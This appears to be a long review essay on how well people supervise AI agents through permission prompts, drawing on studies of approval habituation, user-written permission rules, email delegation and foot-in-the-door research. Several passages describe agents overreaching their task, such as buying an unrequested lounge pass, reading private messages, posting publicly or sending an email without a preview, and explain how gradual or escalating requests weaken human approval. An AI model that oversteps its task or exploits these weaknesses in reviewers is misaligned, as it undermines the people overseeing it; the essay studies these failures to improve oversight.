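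In Kunar and colleagues' experiments, people searched for a letter T among many Ls and could miss it by giving up early, whereas a short command in a permission prompt is in plain view. Reviewers are more likely to miss a dangerous command because they have stopped reading or are already about to press "yes". Rarity can also have the opposite effect on judgement, making people stricter about borderline cases. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compares the two findings.

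| Reviewers | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev's players | About 34% | About 66% |
| Vance and colleagues' students, fixed warning | About a third | 87% at first, 55% after three weeks |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% |

Anthropic's testers saw bad requests least often and caught the smallest share of them, but the studies differed in more than how rare bad requests were. The students had memorised what to reject. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did worse than the students even though half of the requests they saw were unsafe, probably because the unsafe requests looked legitimate.

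Anthropic's experiment can't separate the effects of rarity and habituation, because a tester who has seen 50 prompts has also seen 50 harmless ones. A little of the decline in reading may be sensible. Someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are and then sees n harmless ones could estimate the chance that the next is dangerous as 1/(n + 2), which is one in 7 after 5 prompts and one in 52 after 50. That is a reason to read less carefully, but not to approve a clearly dangerous command after reading it.

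### A larger request in the same box

Once the shop owner's agent has asked her fifty times to approve a harmless test, she is probably a poor safeguard against the one command that would wipe the site. Research on warnings gives good reason to think that the repetition is part of the cause.

It is much less clear how she would answer when the agent first asks to use the company card. The dangerous command in the experiment was a single action, and the prompts before it didn't gradually escalate. Habituation depends on how often a request appears and how similar it looks to earlier ones, not on how large it is. If the card request appeared on a separate screen, with an amount and a merchant's name, it might well get her full attention even after hundreds of routine approvals.

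A tester might treat a dangerous command like the routine ones if it appears in the same approval box. Vance and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Sunshine and colleagues in which people remembered how they had answered earlier security warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk or the context had changed. Claude Code's approval box also includes a "don't ask again" option, so a tester in the habit of approving single commands could easily grant a lasting approval in the same way.

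Even that would not show that small approvals had made her more willing to hand over the card. Anthropic reports no catch rate for testers who saw the dangerous command as their first prompt. If they had also approved it 83% of the time, the earlier approvals would have caused few of the misses, and a reviewer asked for a large permission at the start might be just as careless.

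## People supervising an assistant with email, money and private data

Requests from an everyday assistant are often harder to judge than a command that wipes a website, which almost any owner would want to refuse. Some people, for example, would welcome travel insurance they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the 18 scripted actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, served the day's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's private messages.

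The study compared three designs. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, a language model had screened the actions in advance. Eight ran automatically, and the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, went to the 44 participants for approval. In the third, 35 people first set four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they could let the assistant go ahead, make it ask first or forbid the action. The rules didn't cover five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, so these ran without a prompt.

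Rule-writers blocked the least overreach, at 39.6%, compared with 59.6% for people who approved every action and 53.9% for people with model screening. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference from the model-screened group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't clearly save time either. Rule-writers spent an average of 129 seconds on their decisions, including setup, and people who approved every action spent 142, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

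### Why most rules settled nothing in advance

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule leaves each decision for later, so most participants had made few decisions in advance despite the time they spent writing rules.

That was often a sensible choice, because they didn't know which actions were coming and three of the four categories mixed wanted and unwanted ones. A rule against spending money would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. The few "never" rules blocked 31 cases of overreach and 11 actions that the day's goals required.

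People's willingness to share data also depends on who will use it and why. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, in which 203 people set data permissions for an imagined assistant. The same person would share a type of data, such as location, with one app but not with another, so any single rule about location would get some of those cases wrong.

But mixed cases can't be the whole reason. Both private-data actions in Yan's script were overreach, so a "never" rule would not have blocked anything legitimate, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Before writing their rules, participants had judged two examples from each category. In 22 cases, a rule-writer answered "do it automatically" to both examples or "never" to both, but only 11 of these became the matching rule. Two examples are not much to base a lasting rule on, but some people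 do seem reluctant to commit to a rule even when they have a clear preference.

### How much of the gap selection can explain

When an "ask" rule led to a prompt about an action that overreached, the people who had written the rules approved the action 66.8% of the time (133 of 199). People who were asked about every action approved the same seven actions 40.3% of the time (96 of 238). The two rates are not directly comparable, because someone who had written "never" for private data saw no prompt about bank transactions. The first rate therefore leaves out many of the most likely refusals, and it could be higher even if both groups were equally willing to approve overreach.

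It's possible to put a limit on this effect. The 35 rule-writers each faced seven cases of overreach, or 245 in total. Suppose they were exactly as willing to approve them as the other group:

0.403 × 245 ≈ 99 approvals

Selection raises the approval rate most if all 99 fall among the 199 cases that led to a prompt:

99 / 199 ≈ 50%

So selection can explain at most about 9 of the 26 percentage points between the two rates. The rule-writers gave 34 more approvals than selection could explain even in this most favourable case.

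Counting every case of overreach avoids the problem. In the rule-writing group, 148 of 245 cases ran (60.4%), 133 with a person's approval and 15 under "allow" rules. The last column below is a harsher test because it counts every case that never led to a prompt as a refusal, even those the person had allowed in advance.

| Overreach | Approved by people who saw every action | Approved by rule-writers when prompted | Approved by rule-writers, as a share of all 35 |
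|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% | 54.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% | 48.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% | 42.9% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 48.4% | 42.9% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% | 54.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% | 48.6% |
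| All seven | 40.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Even on that count, the rule-writers approved at least as much as the other group in every row, though the difference was negligible for the airport call and small for the bank transactions.

### Whether writing the rules made people more willing

Yan describes the result as a gap between preference and commitment, where commitment means fixing a decision in advance. The results fit poorly with commitment in the foot-in-the-door sense, where agreeing to small requests makes people more likely to agree to large ones. An "ask" rule grants no permission, so writing one isn't a small agreement of this kind. The people who had to decide on every action said yes to more small requests, including the five harmless ones that rule-writers never had to approve. The foot-in-the-door effect should have led this group to approve the most overreach, but it approved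 the least.

The rule-writers didn't stick closely to their earlier answers either. They approved 24 of the 56 prompts that asked about a kind of overreach they had answered "never" to before the simulated day began.

A weaker version of the commitment explanation is harder to dismiss. Someone who chooses "ask" over "never" for a type of action has accepted that it may sometimes be fine, and might then find it easier to approve. A study could test this by giving half the participants "ask" rules that someone else wrote and comparing their approvals with those of participants who chose the same rules themselves.

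The rule-writers may also have felt that their rules already protected them, so anything that reached them seemed acceptable. I find this plausible, but the study doesn't directly support it. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, and rule-writers did not differ reliably from either of the other groups on any of the five ratings of their experience. But with only 35 rule-writers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and people can feel safe without rating their control higher.

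Haste is a less likely explanation, because rule-writers spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 8 for people who approved everything. The 8-second average includes trivial requests, though, so those people may still have spent longer on the overreach.

People in the model-screened group approved 46.1% of the overreach they saw, even though it made up seven of their ten prompts and they had been told in the instructions that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. Overreach was too common in this group for rarity to explain the approvals. Many of these people probably read the requests and didn't object.

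That would be reasonable for some requests. Nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, for example. Yan defined overreach as going beyond the assigned task, which doesn't always go against the person's wishes, and told participants that there were no right or wrong answers. A blocking rate of 40% therefore doesn't mean that rule-writers missed 60% of the harmful requests. As with Anthropic's testers, nothing real was at stake, which may have made all three groups more lenient.

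### Recruitment and the registered predictions

The groups may also have differed from the start. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the rule-writing group because it was small. An analysis of the 94 people in the initial sample suggests that the late recruits didn't cause the result. In that sample, rule-writers blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved everything (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2).

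However, only 16 of the 94 were rule-writers. If each design had an equal chance, the expected number would be about 31, and chance alone would rarely produce a group so small. The study counted only complete submissions, so the group may be small because more people gave up when they had to write rules. Those who carried on might then have been more patient or agreeable than people in the other groups. This is speculation, but even the initial sample may not be a clean random comparison.

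The study was preregistered, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Its two directional predictions failed. The analysis of what happened after people chose "ask" was exploratory, so it is better evidence of where the extra approvals occurred than of why people gave them.

### Drafting an email and sending it

Letting an agent draft emails is a smaller permission than letting it send them. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured people's comfort with both. Its system organises seminars by planning whom to contact, drafting the emails and tracking the replies. Ten people aged 21 to 30, all daily users of generative AI, used it on two consecutive days to schedule four speakers on four dates. A language model played the speakers, some of whom replied late or asked for funding. Participants rated their comfort on a seven-point scale before the first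 session, after it and after the second.

Across four types of email, average comfort with letting the system draft rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8. Comfort with letting it both draft and send rose from about 3 to 4.3, so the gap barely narrowed. After two days of practice, people were still less comfortable letting the system draft and send than they had been letting it draft before they first used it.

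Some of their reasons sound like learning from experience with the system. One participant expected to intervene more at first, then let the system act alone once it had shown it could consistently do the job correctly. Another had begun to skim because the system stopped and raised a flag whenever a reply fell outside its instructions. In a separate test on 100 messages, the best version of the detector behind these flags classified 93% correctly. The errors may include problems it failed to flag, which a person who skims would probably miss too.

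Clarification emails, which the agent sends when something is ambiguous, seemed to be an exception. Participants' comfort with letting the agent send them unapproved rose from 3.0 to 3.9 after the first day and then stayed there, a change too small to be statistically reliable with ten people. Long and colleagues see these emails as a natural boundary for delegation. Their reasoning is good, because the agent needs to clarify something when it meets a situation that nobody planned for, and its record with routine invitations is little guide to how it will cope. The ratings are weaker support, because a rise of 0.9 is not much smaller than the average rise of 1.3, and a study of ten people can't reliably tell the two apart.

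The study also had no comparison group. Ratings might have risen because participants got used to the questions or wanted to please the researchers who had built the system. More importantly, participants rated how comfortable they would feel, and none of them had to decide whether to give up approval. Later, two organisers used the system with real email in three deployments of 4 to 12 days, after at least two hours of practice in simulation. The study required them to approve every action, so we can't tell whether they would have let the system send email by itself after a good record.

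### An email sent without a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked people for their reactions after an agent had actually sent an email. Twenty undergraduate computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's machine, to find a tuition deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check which file to submit for a grade. The documents were synthetic, and the email went to a test account.

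After each task, the students rated on a five-point scale how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. Trust was 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 for the rest. All 20 students brought up that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One acknowledged telling it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the person accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had not acted without permission.

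They argue that high stakes alone don't make people want control. Submitting the wrong file could hurt a student's grade, yet the submission check had the lowest demand for approval of the five tasks. But the agent only recommended a file there, and the student could still check it before submitting. The comparison is therefore between an agent that advises and one that acts, and it is based on a single email.

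The students also rated the email task the least successful, at 3.70 on average, compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks. Some of the loss of trust may therefore reflect a weaker result, and a mediocre email is a good reason to want a preview. The students were also reacting to one version of one agent, which sent messages without showing a draft first. They might have trusted it much more if it had shown one.

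Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so the differences between tasks could partly reflect practice or novelty. On the next task, the internship comparison, the wish for approval fell to 2.50, slightly below its level for the first task. The surprise over the email doesn't seem to have made students want more control over advice. If distrust of one kind of action doesn't spread to others, confidence in one kind may not spread very far either, although this study didn't test that.

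### From advice to outward action

People seem more hesitant to let an agent act on something than to let it prepare it, and a good experience with the agent's preparation only partly removes that hesitation. Surveys that ask broadly about "communication" can miss this, because someone may be glad to have an agent write their emails but still want to send them personally. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) had 289 US adults each rate nine tasks from different parts of life, and communication was among the areas they were more willing to automate. In their written answers, participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person kept the final say.

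People who want the final say over an assistant's actions may still approve ones they never requested. In Yan's study, 31 of 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for sending and publishing. All 31 then approved the call to the airport, and 15 approved a public post about their trip that they hadn't requested. The students' strong wish to approve emails may therefore be a poor guide to how many bad ones they would stop. Pochampally and colleagues measured that wish and Long and colleagues measured comfort, but neither study tested people with an email they should have refused.

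People also don't treat all outward actions alike. Among those who reviewed every action, 88.2% allowed the airport call but only 20.6% allowed the public post, though both would have reached other people. Reading private messages affects nobody else directly, and 35.3% allowed it, the same share as for travel insurance. A stage that permits "contacting people" would therefore combine actions that most people accept with others that most refuse.

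Suppose the shop owner's agent has drafted replies to her customers for a month and now asks to send them itself. Long and colleagues' results suggest that she would be more comfortable with this than at the start, but still hesitant. She might compromise by making it ask before sending each email, so she could stop a reply promising a refund she can't afford, provided she reads it and is willing to say no. None of the three studies followed anyone from approving drafts to granting permission to send, so they can't show whether a month of good drafts would make her more likely to let that reply through.

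## People asked for a small favour before a large one

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how agreeing to a small favour for a stranger affects people's response to a larger request. *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reported the first two experiments and named the foot-in-the-door effect. The results are in one respect easier to interpret than data from agent users, who may grant an agent more autonomy because it has done well so far. A homeowner who signs a petition learns nothing about whether she would like a billboard in her front yard, so a good record can't explain any increase in her willingness to have one.

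### From soap questions to a home visit

In the first experiment, a caller asked housewives to let a team of men into their homes to list and classify all their household products. Of the women who received only this call, 22.2% agreed, compared with 52.8% of those who had also taken a call some days earlier and answered a few questions about the soaps they used.

These women had also dealt with the organisation before, which alone might have reassured them. Freedman and Fraser therefore added two more groups. Some women agreed to answer the soap questions, but the caller then postponed the interview. Others only heard about the organisation and its work. Of the women who had agreed without answering anything, 33.3% accepted the visit, compared with 27.8% of those who had only heard about the organisation.

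The percentages correspond to 19, 12, 10 and 8 women out of 36. The gap between the women who answered the questions and those who received one call is 31 points. Because the groups are small, its 95% interval runs from about 9 to 52 points, so an effect is likely but its size is very uncertain. The gap between answering the questions and only agreeing to answer them is 19 points, with an interval from −3 to 42. This suggests that people have to carry out the small favour for it to matter, but chance could also explain the difference.

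In the second experiment, a researcher asked homeowners to put up a large billboard in their front yard telling people to drive carefully. Two weeks earlier, someone else had asked most of them for a much smaller favour, either to display a little sign or to sign a petition. The sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

| Request two weeks earlier | Agreed to the billboard |
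|---|---|
| Small sign about safe driving | 19 of 25 (76.0%) |
| Petition about safe driving | 11 of 23 (47.8%) |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 10 of 21 (47.6%) |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 9 of 19 (47.4%) |
| None | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |

People agreed most often when the two requests matched in both issue and task. When only one matched, they agreed no more often than when neither did. The person who asked about the billboard gave no sign of any connection with the earlier visitor, so familiarity with the requester can't explain the results.

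Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that Freedman and Fraser counted everyone they approached, including people who refused the small request, and never reported how many agreed to it. The experiment therefore shows the effect of being asked, and we have to assume that most people agreed to the small request.

Counting everyone, including those who refused the small favour, was still the right choice. Suppose that 80% of people will do a stranger a small favour, that 20% of all people would accept a billboard, and that everyone who would accept one is among the 80%. Then 25% of those who did the small favour would accept a billboard, even if the favour changed nobody's mind. Dropping the refusers would make the favour appear to raise acceptance from 20% to 25%. The same problem affects any comparison between agent users who have granted a small permission and users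 who haven't.

### How large the effect is

Later experiments found much smaller effects. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the research and found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. For two groups of equal size, a correlation r corresponds to a gap in agreement rates of

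2r × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of both groups together who agree. If 22.2% of people agree without a small request, as in the home-visit experiment, the gap comes to about 16 percentage points, and about 38% would agree after one. If only 5% would agree otherwise, the gap is about 10 points, which triples the rate. By the same formula, the home-visit experiment found a correlation of about 0.32, and the best billboard group one of about 0.59.

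A 16-point effect is large enough to matter, but an experiment with 36 people per group would detect it only about 30% of the time. A reliable test would need about 130 per group. Many small studies should therefore find nothing even if the effect is real. The published average may also be too high, because journals have tended to prefer positive results.

Dillard and colleagues found that the topic had to be prosocial, meaning that agreeing helps other people or a good cause. The time between the two requests made no difference, but receiving an incentive with the first one did. Meta-analyses by Beaman and colleagues (1983) and by Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986) found that the delay and the difficulty of the small request mattered relatively little. Fern and colleagues found the effect whether the same person or different people made the two requests.

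*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* is the most direct check on the original work, which it repeated in Poland and Ukraine. Asking for the small favour first worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. Non-significant results don't prove that the effect is zero, but a technique that failed in three of four tests is a weak basis for predicting what reviewers will do. According to the paper, no later study has matched the size of the original effect. A brief search found no preregistered replication.

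### Why one yes might lead to another

Freedman and Fraser suggested that a person who helps a stranger without pressure or payment may come to see herself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". The psychologist Daryl Bem later developed this idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their attitudes from what they do, especially when they see no outside reason for doing it. On this account, a homeowner who signs a petition concludes that she is public-spirited and later finds it harder to refuse a billboard.

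This theory predicts that paying people for the small favour will weaken the effect, because the money explains why they agreed. Dillard and colleagues' finding that incentives matter is consistent with this. The theory also predicts that refusing a request will make people less helpful. *To comply or not comply* (Snyder and Cunningham, 1975) tested this by asking 30 people to answer 8 survey questions, which almost anyone would do, and another 32 people to answer 50, which almost anyone would refuse. A different organisation then asked both groups to answer 30 questions. Compared with people who had received no earlier request, those who had agreed to the short survey were more willing, and those who had refused the long one were less willing.

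In two short studies that raise a difficulty for the theory, Dolinski (2009) showed that people ordinarily receive several requests a day, and grant some and refuse others. A homeowner would have dealt with dozens in the two weeks between the petition and the billboard. If agreeing to the petition can change how she sees herself, it is hard to see why her responses to the other requests wouldn't change it again. A campaigner at the door may be more memorable than a colleague asking to borrow a stapler, but the theory gives no rule for which requests should count.

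A closely related explanation is that people want to be consistent. The homeowner remembers what she agreed to and would feel uncomfortable acting against it, even if her view of herself hasn't changed. This explains the 76% in the group with two matching requests better than the 47% in the other groups, because someone who has signed a petition to keep California beautiful isn't obviously being consistent when she lets a stranger put a billboard in front of her house. An early experiment, *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity*, also found no difference between requests on the same issue and requests on different ones.

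Alternatively, people may change their view of requests rather than of themselves. The homeowner said yes once and found it painless, so she would be less wary of the next person who asks. This would explain why the effect can persist when both the requester and the issue change. It is also the explanation closest to learning, although she has learned only that saying yes is usually harmless, which has little to do with the merits of billboards.

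*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviews evidence for six processes: self-perception, consistency, commitment, conformity, attributions (how people explain behaviour) and reactance (resistance to feeling pushed). Burger argues that each can influence whether people agree to the larger request, and that their combined effects account for the results. He is probably right that no single process explains everything. But the processes can have opposite effects, and a theory with six of them can explain almost any result afterwards. It is much less useful for predicting what will happen in a new setting, such as a permission prompt.

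### When the second request comes at once

In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) studied people who agreed to a small request and then received a larger one, either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone else. In three of the four combinations, people agreed more often than a control group that received only the large request. When the same person made the larger request immediately, people were less willing to agree than the control group.

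Self-perception doesn't easily explain this result, since someone who did a favour a minute ago has very recent evidence that she is helpful. Reactance explains it better, because a person who comes straight back for more seems to be taking advantage. The homeowner may also feel that she has already done her share. The result doesn't contradict the meta-analyses, which looked at delay and requester separately. An average over all studies with a short delay can hide a problem that arises with only one kind of requester.

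Yet a second request sometimes works even when it comes soon after the first and from the same source. In 1978, Peter Reingen found that students were more likely to donate to a heart-disease charity if they had just answered a few questions about it. In *Fund-Raising on the Web*, Guéguen and Jacob (2001) invited 1,008 people to a humanitarian organisation's website. Some were asked to sign a petition before they were asked to donate, and they were more likely to comply with the donation request than those who went directly to it. This result might differ from Chartrand and colleagues' because a web page can't seem pushy in the way a person can, but that doesn't explain Reingen's result, since his students were dealing with a person.

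The door-in-the-face technique reverses this order. The requester first asks for something so large that most people refuse, then asks for less. Dillard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 for this technique, but only when the smaller request followed quickly. This seems to conflict with Snyder and Cunningham, whose participants became less helpful after refusing a request. But in door-in-the-face the same person usually makes both requests, so the smaller one looks like a concession that deserves one in return.

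An agent could produce this sequence without intending to persuade. Suppose the shop owner refuses to let her agent read her whole documents folder, and the agent then asks for one subfolder. She may agree because the agent needs only that subfolder, which is a good reason, or because the request now seems modest next to the first. If the subfolder holds her tax records, she should refuse regardless of what the agent asked for first.

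### People who show the effect and people who don't

An average effect of 16 points could mean that everyone becomes slightly more willing or that some people become much more willing. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) developed a questionnaire measuring *preference for consistency*, or how much people want to be consistent and to appear so to others. They found the foot-in-the-door effect in people with high scores but not in those with low scores. Guadagno and colleagues (2001) found that low scorers may even become less willing after agreeing to something small. If half of a group showed no effect, a 16-point average would mean a gap of about 31 points in the other half.

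A strong preference for consistency could make someone a worse reviewer or a better one. A shop owner who cares about consistency may find it harder to refuse to let an agent run commands after she has let it make edits. She may also find it harder to abandon a limit she set on the first day, such as never letting the agent use the company card. If so, her first commitment would matter more than her score. Neither experiment involved people supervising anyone or anything, so a high score is at most a reason to have somebody else check a reviewer's decisions to widen permissions.

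Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, studied another trait, how clear and stable a picture people have of themselves. They asked some students to sign a letter to the president supporting aid for the homeless, and a few days later phoned all the students to ask for help with a food drive. The usual effect appeared among students with a clear and stable self-image, but not among those with a less clear one. This fits self-perception fairly well, because a person who takes her own actions as evidence of who she is needs a self-image to which she can add that evidence. It fits a desire for consistency about equally well.

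*Implicit theories and compliance with the foot-in-the-door technique* (Gamian-Wilk and Lachowicz-Tabaczek, 2007) reports a series of studies with 698 students. People who believe that personality can change showed the foot-in-the-door effect when the requests were relatively difficult, and people who believe that it is fixed showed it when the requests were relatively simple. The researchers attribute this to differences in how hard the two groups thought the requests were and what they thought they would give up by agreeing. If so, a reviewer's susceptibility depends on what the agent asks for, and a single test couldn't measure it.

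The effect also varies across countries. Results from Poland and Ukraine differed in 2003 and had changed ten years later. Most of the classic experiments were done on Americans from the 1960s to the 1980s, who may have treated a stranger on the telephone very differently from how people do now.

### From a favour to a permission

The requirement for a prosocial topic is probably the largest obstacle to applying this research to agents. Petitions, food drives and charity collections invite people to think of themselves as generous. A shop owner has no such reason to feel generous about giving an agent access to the company card, and wouldn't feel mean for refusing. The home visit is a closer match, because it involved letting strangers look through the household's belongings. The telephone surveys in Hornik and Zaig (1991) are also closer, because people were considerably more willing to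 answer intrusive questions, such as those about income, after answering milder personal ones. The effect can therefore extend to access and private information, though in both cases the requester was conducting research and offered the person nothing in return.

The shop owner, by contrast, benefits from what she allows. If she lets the agent edit pages because it saves her two hours a week, the saved time fully explains her decision. She need not conclude that she is a trusting person, so self-perception theory predicts a weak effect or none. But the saved time also gives her a reason to grant the next permission, and that alone could make approvals rise.

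She also does less than most participants in these experiments did, because the agent does the work once she clicks "allow". She is most like the women who agreed to answer the soap questions but never answered them. They accepted the home visit 11 points more often than women who received only one call, but the interval runs from −9 to 32, so the first request may have had no effect on them. Writing a standing rule takes more effort and might count as carrying something out, but Yan's results from the simulated day with an assistant give little support for this, because most of the rules people wrote granted nothing.

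The requester is also software rather than a person. An agent often makes its second request within seconds of its first, and Chartrand and colleagues found that the technique backfired when the same requester asked again without delay. But people may not resent software for asking again, particularly when they started the task themselves. The closest parallel is Guéguen and Jacob's website study, where the effect still appeared. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because visitors to a charity's website know that people run the charity and will receive the money.

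Results with robots have been less predictable. In an experiment that used door-in-the-face requests, people accepted a robot's extreme request surprisingly often and its small one less often than in the original study, which used a human requester. Two experiments with different techniques can't establish how people respond to machines in general, but they suggest that researchers should test agents directly instead of assuming that a technique works as it does between people.

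Switching the shop owner to a new agent from another company would help separate the explanations. If saying yes has changed how she sees herself, she should be more open to the new agent too. If she has instead learned that her present agent is reliable, most of her confidence shouldn't carry over, except for what she has learned about agents in general. In the billboard experiment, the effect carried over to a different requester with a different cause. The same result with agents would be worrying, because she would be trusting the new agent more before it had shown that it was reliable.

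Freedman and Fraser's participants also received almost no feedback. Nothing between the petition and the billboard could have shown a homeowner that signing had been a mistake. The shop owner can see whether the agent has repaired broken links or damaged pages, and she ought to change her answers accordingly. Her response to damage after an earlier yes depends partly on whether people defend decisions they are responsible for, and foot-in-the-door experiments can't predict it. If the agent does well and she grants it more autonomy, an observer can't tell whether she was persuaded by her earlier agreement or by the agent's results.

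Most of these experiments used one small request and one large one, whereas a Claude Code user may answer hundreds of prompts before granting a broad permission. The effect can't grow by the same amount with every approval. If each yes raised willingness by 16 points, someone who started at 22% would be certain to agree after five. The first few approvals may produce most of the effect, or the effect may wear off as approving becomes too routine to reveal anything about the person doing it. If the shop owner allows 97 requests and refuses three, Snyder and Cunningham's result suggests that the three refusals should make her less willing, and she may remember them best.

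Dolinski's objection is especially relevant to reviewers, who spend most of their day granting and refusing requests. Approving a single test run is unlikely to change how a reviewer sees herself. She is more likely to remember a more deliberate decision, such as letting the agent publish to the live site for the first time, so a trial of the foot-in-the-door effect in reviewers should probably start with decisions like that.

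## Reviewers who see the cases before them change gradually

Foot-in-the-door experiments follow one small request with one large one. An agent's requests can also grow gradually, so that each looks much like the one before. If the shop owner judges each request against the last, she could end up approving something she would have refused at the start.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported four experiments that seem to show this effect. Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims, because a later attempt to repeat one of the experiments failed. The reported figures don't establish that the effect exists.

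### Approving estimates of pennies in a jar

In the first experiment, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. An estimate of how much money the jar held appeared below each photograph. To accept the estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. In the main part of the experiment, they judged 16 estimates and got no feedback until the end.

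The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, chosen at random, the first ten estimates were accurate and the last six were about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round to reach $14 in round 11, and the last six were the same as the first group's. Participants who saw the sudden jump approved 24% of those six estimates, and those who saw the gradual rise approved 52%.

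Gino and Bazerman gave participants a conflict of interest like an auditor's. Participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one estimate in ten and fined them $5 for signing one that was off by more than 10%. If a participant kept the 4% even when fined, signing a $14 estimate was worth, on average:

0.04 × $14 − 0.10 × $5 = $0.06

Someone who knew the estimate was false and cared only about money would therefore end up with slightly more of it by signing. Approvals in this experiment could reflect greed as easily as a failure to notice the false estimate, so the later experiments changed the incentives.

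| Experiment | Participants | What approvers earned | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | More for approving, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | The same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | The same | 58% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | A flat fee | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

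Approvals were much lower when participants earned money for accuracy, but a 16-point gap remained. If the data were sound, greed couldn't explain the whole effect.

### The claim that approvers didn't notice

Gino and Bazerman suggested that people use past behaviour as a benchmark, so anything slightly worse still seems acceptable. They also made the stronger claim that part of this happens without the reviewer's awareness, but their tests of it would be weak even if the data were reliable.

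In the second experiment, participants stopped judging other people's estimates after round 12 and were paid to estimate the contents of the jar themselves. Those who had seen the estimates rise gradually guessed an average of $11.14, and those who had seen them jump suddenly guessed $10.23. The gradual rise seems to have changed how much money participants thought they saw in the jar.

But the change was too small to explain the approvals. For $14 to be within 10% of the true amount, the jar would have to hold at least $12.73. The guesses had a standard deviation of $1.32, so if they followed a bell curve, only about 11% of the gradual group believed the jar held that much. Yet the group had approved 43% of the $14 estimates in the two rounds before. On these figures, most of the approvals came from people who, by their own guesses, should have known the estimate was too high.

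In the third experiment, the gradual group took 5.6 seconds per decision and the other group took 7.4. Gino and Bazerman interpreted the faster decisions as a sign of automatic judgement, but a person who had knowingly decided to sign everything would also be quick.

Participants in the same experiment completed 12 word fragments, such as "F R _ _ _", which could become "fraud" or "fruit". The gradual group produced an average of 0.96 words related to unethical behaviour, and the other group 1.34. A sudden jump from $10 to $14 may well make people think of cheating, but a difference of 0.38 words is weak evidence of what the gradual group noticed.

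The design also gave the two groups different information. People in the sudden-jump group saw ten correct estimates first, so they had a good idea of what $10 in pennies looks like. The gradual group saw estimates that were wrong by more than 10% from round 4 onwards. So even a real difference in approvals might come from the gradual group having seen fewer accurate examples, rather than from the change being gradual.

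A jump in approval in the first experiment is also hard to explain. The gradual group approved 26% of estimates in round 11 and 61% in round 12, although both estimates were about $14. Slowly growing acceptance doesn't explain this, since round 11 was only another 40-cent step. Perhaps participants relaxed once the estimates stopped rising. Approval rates for rounds 4 to 10 would help test this, but Gino and Bazerman reported rates only for the final rounds.

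### Whether the results hold up

In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), Uri, Joe and Leif, the researchers behind the blog Data Colada, presented evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino had co-authored. They had taken their concerns to Harvard Business School in 2021, and a committee of three investigated and wrote the *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino* (Amabile, Kaplan and Cole, 2023). According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success* (2025), the school's report concluded that Gino had committed misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in the four papers. Gino denies any wrongdoing. In 2025 she became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, GBH reported in *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025).

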